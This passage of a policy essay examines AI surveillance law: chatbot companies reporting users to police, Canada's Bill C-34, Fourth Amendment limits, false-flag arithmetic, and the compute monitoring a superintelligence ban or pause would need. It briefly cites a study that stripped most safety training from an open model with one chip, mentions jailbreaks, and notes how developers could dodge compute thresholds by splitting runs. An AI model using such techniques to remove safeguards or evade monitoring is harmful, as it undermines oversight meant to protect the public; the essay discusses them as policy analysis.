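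Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she shared with the company's chatbot, Claude. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) counted two such reports within six weeks, one of them about alleged threats to Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for making either report.

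American law allows AI companies to monitor their users but doesn't require it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies from reading users' communications, but de Mello Barreto lists several exceptions, including the user's consent and emergencies in which a company reasonably believes that someone faces death or serious injury. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, which few people read.

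### What Canada would require

On 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). It would place large chatbot services under a new Digital Safety Commission. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously injure someone else, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they could reach a person.

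The bill would not require companies to call the police. The Commission would publish guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and each company would have to disclose its own criteria, "if any". Each company would also have to disclose how many notifications it made and which agencies received them, which is more than OpenAI has published voluntarily.

Yet the guidelines could change practice considerably. They would cover anything that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, a much lower threshold than the imminent and credible danger OpenAI looks for now. The Commission could recommend a higher threshold, but the bill does not require it to and includes only a general instruction to consider privacy and free expression.

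Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argued in the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* that companies would have to examine vast numbers of lawful conversations to find the few that the bill covers. He said vague duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue would lead companies to send doubtful cases to the police, including private messages that the police would otherwise need a judge's approval to obtain.

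Neilson is probably right about the incentive, but the bill is less clear about whether companies must scan conversations. Under section 12, companies need not search proactively for "harmful content". The bill defines that term by a list that includes incitement and terrorist material but not an adult's suicidal thoughts, so the exemption may not cover them. However, a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, and the model could end a conversation without flagging the account or involving an employee. The bill permits that design but does not favour it, and a separate duty to keep records of compliance might push companies away from it. Neilson also worried that the crisis provision could bring in the RCMP, but that provision directs the user to a service and does not require the company to pass on the conversation.

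Much of this will depend on regulations from a Commission that does not exist yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP as saying that the government expects to need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and issue rules. A parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in the week of 16 November. Geist's main concern was another part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which would require millions of Canadians to verify their age.

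Pressure for stronger measures grew in September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it was unclear whether this meant C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety group, had already called C-34 an "important first step" whose effect would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

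### Reports on bank customers

People who want a reporting duty in the United States often point to banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to record customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. Later rules added suspicious activity reports, which a bank must file when it suspects a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto explains that the Court upheld it partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and did not let the government access banks' records directly without legal process.

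In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and nearly 21 million reports of large cash transactions. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up a median of about 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports. Banks want to file fewer reports, so a low figure serves their interests. Investigators also say that they search the whole database, and that a report nobody reads today may help solve a case in five years. That is a fair defence of the database's usefulness, but it also means that the government keeps files for years on people whom nobody has accused of anything.

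Banks over-report because they may pay a huge penalty for missing money laundering, as TD Bank did in 2024 when it agreed to pay about $3 billion. Reporting an innocent customer costs them almost nothing, because the law protects them from being sued over the report. They must also keep the report secret from the customer, who therefore cannot correct it. An AI company under a similar law would face the same incentives, but it would be reporting conversations about illness, marriage and politics instead of bank transfers.

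### Reports of child abuse images

Federal law already requires online services, including AI companies, to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The services have no duty to look for the material, but many do. OpenAI released a new detection tool in November 2026 along with *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

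The center received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a drop that came partly from combining reports about the same incident. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which reports were urgent because companies sent so many with too little information. Mistakes can also seriously harm the people who are flagged. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google's software had flagged photos a father took of his toddler's groin for a doctor. San Francisco police cleared him, but Google would not restore his account.

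The law works best for images that investigators have seen before. Software can match a copy to the original's fingerprint with very few errors, and possessing the image is itself a crime. A sentence about killing someone has no such fingerprint, may come from a novelist or a frightened teenager, and is usually legal to write.

De Mello Barreto points out that a duty to report without a duty to look may also lead some companies to stop looking. They could run models on customers' devices, or use encryption that lets a model compute an answer without the company seeing the question. Privacy advocates would welcome both, but legislators who had just passed a reporting law might respond by requiring companies to look, which raises a constitutional problem in the United States.

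### Identity checks for cloud customers

Banks' know-your-customer checks usually don't examine what customers say. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to apply such checks to cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet. American chip controls are less effective if a foreign military or criminal group that cannot buy the chips can rent access to them under a false name.

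The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would have had to keep customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

A company cannot know which of its customers are foreign without checking the Americans too, so a rule about foreigners would have affected every customer, much as the June directive did. Cloud companies objected to the cost and to the vague definition of the models they would have to report. They also feared losing business to foreign competitors that didn't check their customers. To report on training, a provider may have to look into a customer's work to find out what it is computing. The identity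 check might also deter dissidents who need anonymity, while a spy agency could probably pass it by using a front company.

Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and Trump's revocation of the 2023 order ended the instruction to collect the AI training reports. The identity checks, the less intrusive half of the proposal, still had a legal basis. The 2023 order had revived them, but they also rested on an order that Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, and the revocation left that order in place.

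### When a company's search becomes the state's

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so police generally need a warrant to read someone's private papers. For decades, it gave little protection to records held by someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records he had shared with his bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Miller's bank had kept his records because the Bank Secrecy Act required it to, so the government could order a company to make a record and then obtain it without a warrant.

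*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this doctrine. The FBI had collected 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant, and the Court ruled five to four that it had needed one. De Mello Barreto identifies three features of the records that decided the case: how revealing they were, how much they covered, and whether a person could avoid creating them. Chatbot logs are clearly revealing and increasingly comprehensive. It is doubtful that they are unavoidable, because people choose what to type, while a phone records its location automatically.

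The Fourth Amendment may protect chatbot conversations even though users choose what to type. People also choose what to write in emails, and a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the amendment protects emails stored with a provider. The government could answer that an email company only delivers messages to someone else, whereas a chatbot company, like a bank, receives the message itself and responds to it. People who confide in a chatbot would find the comparison to a bank strange, but a court might accept it.

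Because the Fourth Amendment binds only the state, *Carpenter* restricts government demands for records but not a company that searches its own servers and volunteers what it finds. OpenAI's referrals therefore raise few constitutional questions in the United States as long as the company really acts on its own.

A law that required the search would change this. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches, even where the rules only authorised the tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made plain that it wanted the results. Courts have upheld the child-safety law because it leaves companies free not to search. As the Ninth Circuit wrote in *United States v. Rosenow*, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." De Mello Barreto relies on this distinction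 to suggest that AI companies could have a similar duty to report.

If a company acts as the state's agent, the search may still be legal. The Court upheld the railroad tests as reasonable because of the danger to the public. But searching everyone's private conversations would be much harder to justify than testing train crews after an accident. If a judge found the search unreasonable, prosecutors could lose the evidence, so a badly drafted scanning law could help a guilty person go free.

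Users get the least constitutional protection when companies monitor them voluntarily, which gives officials a perverse incentive to request monitoring instead of ordering it. *Skinner* suggests that enough government encouragement can also trigger constitutional protection, but users would have to learn of that encouragement before they could challenge it.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

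Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT, and that one in every million poses a real threat. That makes 1,200 dangerous people. A filter that catches 99 percent of threats will find 1,188 of them and miss 12. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it will flag almost 1.2 million harmless people. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is the number of true flags divided by all flags:

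1,188 ÷ (1,188 + 1,199,999) ≈ 0.1 percent

So about 999 out of every 1,000 flags are wrong, even though the filter makes the right decision about 99.9 percent of users. Dangerous people are so rare that a tiny error rate among the rest swamps them. These numbers are invented, and changing them shows which ones matter:

| Real threats | Harmless users flagged | True flags | False flags | False flags per true one |
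|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1,188 | 1.2 million | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 1,188 | 12,000 | About 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 119 | 1.2 million | About 10,000 |

Catching every harmful user would add only 12 true flags to the first row. Flagging fewer harmless users by mistake would do far more good.

Human review would remove many of the mistakes, but strangers would be reading the private conversations of 1.2 million harmless people a week. If each flag took ten minutes to check, the work would occupy 5,000 full-time reviewers. Even if they correctly dismissed 99 percent of the false flags and kept all the true ones, they would still report about 12,000 innocent people to the police each week, along with the 1,188 dangerous ones.

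OpenAI's actual referrals average somewhere above 15 a week, far below this scale. Its threshold for referring someone must account for most of the difference. That is reassuring about current practice, but referrals could rise a great deal if a law with heavy penalties persuaded the company to lower its threshold.

### Narrowing what companies watch for

De Mello Barreto would limit any mandate to catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or hacking critical infrastructure. Software would scan only for indicators defined in advance, and companies could not send the government any conversation the software had not flagged. Companies would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could not use the data to pursue lesser crimes, and people could sue over improper access to their data.

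These limits would deal with much of the civil liberties complaint, though with a narrow category, a larger share of the flags would be false. People who are trying to build a biological weapon are much rarer than one in a million, so the filter would have to be extremely precise, and many of the people it flagged would be biologists. The possible harm is also far greater, which may justify more false flags. The categories would have to stay narrow too, but such lists grow, partly because few people would object to each addition. In 2024, for example, Congress added child sex trafficking and enticement to what online services must report.

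A high threshold for telling the police protects innocent users, but it also kept OpenAI from reporting Van Rootselaar. Any threshold will lead companies to report some innocent people or miss some dangerous ones. A law could at least require companies to publish their thresholds, as C-34 would, and protect a company that decides in good faith not to report someone. Banks, by contrast, are protected when they report a customer and can be penalized when they fail to.

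Warrants would help after a company reports a user to the police. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill that senators and representatives introduced in March 2026, would require a warrant before the government could compel a company to hand over chatbot logs. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) supports the bill but notes that a company could still hand over logs voluntarily, which is how OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports reach the police. The foundation suggests requiring the user's clear and informed consent first. That would suit routine sharing, but someone planning a murder would not consent, so Congress would need an exception for emergencies. The company could then send only the threatening messages, and the police could get a warrant for the rest, including the chatbot's replies that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer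 says are missing.

A filter can also refuse a request without reporting the user. Chatbots do this constantly, and a user who is wrongly flagged is then denied an answer but not visited by the police. Refusal may be most of the protection needed against biological weapons, because the danger lies in the help the model gives. A persistent user can try a jailbreak or switch to another company's model, which is why de Mello Barreto wants developers to warn one another. They could often do so by sharing the method of attack without the user's name.

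A chatbot's refusal is much less useful against someone who already has a gun. The conversation is then mainly evidence of what the person intends, and refusing to discuss it doesn't reduce the danger. Reporting users to the police is therefore easier to defend for ordinary violence, which the state frontier laws do not cover, than for the catastrophes those laws were written to prevent.

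## How much monitoring would a ban or a pause need?

A government that bans certain kinds of AI has to monitor the people who might build them. How many people it must monitor depends on how much equipment the banned work takes and how precisely the law defines that work.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on the most advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this punishment to the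 penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

The Sanders bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold. It would start immediately and end when the new department had a full staff and clear rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

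After the pause, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would be a full licensing regime, and it would start earlier than the FDA comparison suggests, because the government would review a company's plans before it trained a model.

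The bill is very unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but its central idea may outlast it. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought that some Republicans might support it. Some people in the AI industry also want a ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the sponsors that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

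### Traits that today's models already have

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and hacking into computers by getting around restrictions.

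Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that this would outlaw the AI that leading companies already use. One listed trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors stated in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

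Schlangen's objection is strong because researchers would have to decide whether to keep working before a court ruled on what "automate" means. A court might read it as covering only research done entirely without humans, since the press release's wording is not the legal definition of the crime. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. If nearly every frontier developer is breaking the law, prosecutors choose whom to charge, and the events of 2026 give little reason to trust their choice.

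Sanders and Casar may have intended a narrower bill. Sanders objected to letting companies make their products "even more advanced", and Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. They could fix much of the problem by exempting models already on sale and defining how much research a system must automate to be covered.

The word "possess" matters most for monitoring because many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them privately. Taken literally, a ban on possessing a model that can deceive humans would apply to a student with a copy on a hard drive. The government could not enforce it thoroughly without searching private computers.

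The ban on traits would also require more intrusive inspections of companies than the pause would. An inspector can estimate how much computing a data centre does by counting its chips and measuring its electricity use, but would have to test a model to discover that it deceives people. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Confirming the destruction would be hard because a copy could fit on one portable drive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

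### Finding the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for regulating AI through its hardware. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which officials can count, detect in use and keep from particular users, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features.

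A government could use this concentration in three steps. It could register each advanced chip at the factory and require its owners to report every sale, as many countries do with cars. It could then make data centres report how many chips they run and who rents them. Finally, inspectors could visit the sites and check the reports against the machines. Roll Call reported that Representative Ro Khanna has called for something like the last step internationally, through an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

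The United States briefly tried the second step. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report any data centre cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the precision commonly used for training, so the requirement covered very few sites and no private individuals.

Chip tracking would start with many chips already unaccounted for. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. One proposed remedy is to have each chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the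 chip is nearby. The government would learn nothing about anyone's private life from the location of a chip in a large data centre, but it would learn the address of anyone who kept one at home.

Sastry and colleagues warned that monitoring could expose personal information and trade secrets, and that control of computing power could concentrate power in a few governments or companies. To reduce these risks, they recommended exempting small-scale AI computing and ordinary computing, using privacy-protecting technology, and adding legal safeguards to the controls. Exempting small users is the most important of these recommendations for civil liberties, and the hardest to keep to.

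### Checking a training run without reading it

An inspector who could read a developer's code and data would learn its most valuable secrets and perhaps a great deal about its customers. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to reveal less. Each chip would occasionally store a short mathematical fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, check that their fingerprints matched the record, and repeat small pieces of the training on computers that both sides trusted. They would not need to take away a copy of the model to learn whether the developer had broken the limit.

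In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for agreements between rival states. They found six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Combining several methods would make cheating harder, and no single method would have to monitor everything. But many of the devices have not yet been built or tested against a determined government. The RAND team also wanted safeguards against abuse and concentrated power.

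In *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarises a later RAND paper that urges the government to spend money now on visibility into computing power and on technology to verify possible agreements, because nobody knows which AI strategy will turn out best. A monitoring system built on that advice would exist before Congress had decided its purpose.

Even if privacy technology hides the contents of a training run, officials could change what the monitoring checks for. A software update could lower a chip's reporting threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^23. Surveillance under Section 215 grew when officials reinterpreted one word in the statute. A software update would be even less visible, unless the manufacturer had to publish the code and the chips refused to run unpublished versions.

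### From 32,000 chips to 32

An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second. Training usually achieves less, so suppose that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds. Each chip therefore contributes:

4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips. The power estimates below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

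| Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power | Who uses this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Hawley-Blumenthal bill; Biden's 2023 order |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Sanders-Casar pause; EU rules for the riskiest models |
| 10^24 | 320 | 450 kilowatts | MIRI's draft treaty, discussed below |
| 10^23 | 32 | 45 kilowatts | No major proposal |

A site with 32,000 chips needs a large building and a contract with a power company. Officials could probably find all such sites without learning anything about the public. But 32 chips fit in four servers and use about as much electricity as 40 American homes. At around $30,000 a chip, they cost about $1 million, which a university department or a medium-sized company can afford. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, or split a run between sites, much as people split cash deposits to stay under a bank's reporting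 limit.

The threshold would have to fall over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Going from 10^26 to 10^23 takes about ten halvings. At that rate, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need 32 in less than seven years, even if chips did not improve.

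The estimate is rough. Each halving could plausibly have taken 5 to 14 months, which puts the whole fall at four to twelve years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that most of the gains depended on scale, so people with a few dozen chips had benefited much less than the large companies. But AI now speeds up AI research, and chips have improved. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the H100's theoretical speed, which would reduce the 32 chips to about 14.

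By the same arithmetic, a long ban would probably need much wider monitoring than a short pause. If a pause began with a limit of 10^25 operations and lasted two years, the computation needed to reach a given ability would halve three times, so officials would have to lower the limit to an eighth of its starting level to hold back the same abilities. A training run at that limit would use about 400 chips and would still be done by companies and laboratories. After ten years and 15 halvings, the limit would have to fall by a factor of more than 30,000, to what one chip can do in nine days. A ban would probably slow algorithmic research, since researchers test new ideas by training models, but the slowdown would have to be enormous to keep monitoring confined to large sites for decades.

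A milder use of thresholds avoids this problem. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better algorithms also help the biggest developers, who usually reach a new ability first. A law that makes only those developers test and report can therefore give everyone else warning before a new ability spreads to smaller developers, and its threshold can stay high or even rise. This works for a safety mandate meant to give people time to prepare, but not for a permanent ban on an ability, which would also have to stop people who could develop it ten years later on a single server.

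Open-weight models make a ban even harder to enforce, because the developer has already paid for most of the training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of the safeguards from one of Meta's open models with a single chip and a budget of less than $200. Enforcing a limit on training runs would not have detected that work. A government could stop companies from publishing new weights, but it could not retrieve copies already on thousands of computers around the world.

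Some advocates of a ban accept a low threshold for monitoring. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips would take about five years to reach the training limit, which leaves a safety margin against cheating, but the rule would bring many university laboratories under supervision. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. That would slow the fall in the threshold, but it would require governments to police research as well as hardware.

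In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggested an even lower limit of eight of the best chips from 2024. Owning more than that without supervision would be illegal, even in a garage.

### When the danger fits in a house

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing things to pulling balls from an urn. Most are white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His main example was a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. A tiny fraction of people would use one, and punishing them afterwards would be too late, so the state would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance.

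Bostrom imagined a state in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour, and the officers could look and listen before deciding whether to act. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose, and he did not recommend building the system now. He warned that even preparing for "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk that somebody will turn the key. He argued that if an invention that threatens civilisation appears, only very effective policing or an equally drastic change in people's motives could save it.

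Training frontier AI still takes a large data centre and a great deal of money. That makes it more like a nuclear programme, which international inspectors can monitor without entering ordinary homes, than a home-made bomb. But if dangerous AI becomes a thousand times cheaper every seven years, which uranium enrichment has not, it will become more like the home-made bomb, and monitoring would have to extend into ordinary homes.

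The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, a strategy they call "nonproliferation" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider it brittle because malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule and one leak can undo years of restriction. They argue that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments need increasingly harsh measures to keep the policy working. They add that the policy makes the public depend on a handful of companies, and that a flaw in one model can affect everyone who uses it.

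Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into making society more resilient to attacks from any source. Defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whether or not the design came from AI. These defences keep working after a model leaks, and they place few burdens on people who use AI lawfully.

In their July 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the two also questioned whether expert guesses can justify extraordinary government measures. They argued that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good objection to sending people to prison for 20 years over a trait that "could lead to" disaster. It is less convincing against a duty to register a data centre, since governments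 often impose modest burdens to reduce uncertain dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change society gradually, over decades, which would give defenders time to adapt. METR's finding that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research makes that expectation less likely to hold. But the acceleration also supports their argument about monitoring, because training would become cheaper sooner and a fixed threshold would go out of date faster.

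### Can predictable law answer the objection?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) agrees with the critics that a ban rests on force. Under the proposed ban, all chips that can train or run large AIs would go into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers would destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky wants states to announce this clearly in advance so that no strike is needed.

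The argument contrasts lawful force with that of a bandit, who may attack anyone at any time. A functioning state tells people what it will punish, so they can avoid punishment by obeying. For example, people know that if they pay their taxes, nobody will come to arrest them. Under this argument, lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

This answers part of the civil liberties complaint. By Yudkowsky's standard, a published limit of eight chips is far better than the unpublished standard behind the June directive, because anyone can tell whether they are within the limit. The Sanders-Casar bill is weakest by that standard where it covers traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, because nobody can reliably predict which traits a prosecutor will think qualify.

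Making a law predictable does not answer the complaint about surveillance. Bostrom's freedom tags would be perfectly predictable, and a person could avoid trouble by behaving well on camera all day. Yudkowsky admits that predictable laws can still be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest. An inspection threshold that falls every few years is also less predictable than a fixed one, because a laboratory could buy its servers legally and become subject to inspection a few years later without having changed anything.

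Yudkowsky accepts the brittleness objection, arguing that closing 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people at risk, because another company or country would build the same system slightly later. A national ban on new data centres has the same weakness. Yudkowsky told supporters of one such ban, probably Sanders's March bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad. The supporters later added limits on chip exports. Casar has heard a related objection from people, including some in the tech industry, who oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders-Casar bill would require the new department to seek such agreements, but the pause could begin without them.

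Both sides therefore think a partial ban would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should build defences that still work after AI spreads. Yudkowsky thinks no defence would work against something much smarter than humanity, so the ban has to work everywhere. If he is right about superintelligence, supervising a university's servers is a minor burden. But he is also asking people who doubt that premise to accept a monitoring system that must keep extending to smaller computers, with no end date.

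A temporary pause would need much less monitoring. Monitoring could stay limited to large companies for a few years, provided that Congress fixed the threshold in the statute and the pause ended on a set date. The Sanders-Casar bill firmly guarantees neither condition, since its pause ends when the department is ready and its permanent ban depends on traits rather than computing power. A temporary pause would also have to produce something useful, such as better defences or a reliable way to control more capable models, because the same abilities would be cheaper to build by the time it ended.

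## Is approval before release a restraint on speech?

The Sanders-Casar bill would require approval before release even after the bill's pause ends. Requiring approval takes much less monitoring than banning possession, because developers apply to the government themselves. Its main legal weakness in the United States is that it may violate the First Amendment. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a law that requires permission first is a prior restraint.

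American law usually deals with harmful speech after it is published. A newspaper that libels someone may have to pay damages, but it does not have to show the article to an official before printing it. According to the article Encode carried, this preference grew out of a long history of censors trying to control printing presses. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court called preventing restraints before publication the "chief purpose" of press freedom. A censor decides before the public has seen the work, so nobody else can judge whether it was dangerous. Writers who need a licence may also avoid anything that could annoy the person who grants it.

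### Two professors and their encryption programs

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, a related mathematical tool. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd, and he built Snuffle around a hash function to make the point. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" his academic paper, his code or even his instructions in English. The department dropped its claim over the paper in 1995, after he sued.

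The Commerce Department took over export controls on civilian encryption in 1996 and kept the licensing rules. Posting code online counted as exporting it, although printing the same code in a book did not. Officials could refuse a licence if the export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and no court could review the refusal. They had 90 days to decide, unless they referred the application to the president, who had no deadline.

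In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit struck down these rules by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code, the readable text of a program, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, but that this would not entitle officials to license speech. The ruling also depended heavily on the fact that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked procedural safeguards.

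Fletcher emphasised that the decision was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote. She gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who download encryption code want to encrypt messages and have no interest in reading the code.

The opinion has less legal force than its fame suggests. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the panel could do so.

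Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The court said national security could outweigh free speech if the government showed that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". It sent the case back because the rules had changed, without deciding whether they were constitutional.

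"Code is speech" is too simple a summary of the law. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The case concerned files for 3D-printing guns. Their publisher lost because it had not explained what the files expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add the details. It has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

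### How well does the comparison fit AI?

In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, EFF applied this history to the June directive. It accepted that AI models raise new questions but called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" and especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

The June directive is very close to the encryption rules in the discretion it gave officials. If Rozenshtein is right about the directive's legal basis, Commerce used the same Export Administration Regulations that Bernstein had challenged. The encryption rules at least had a published standard, though a vague one, and a partial deadline, while Commerce published neither for Fable 5.

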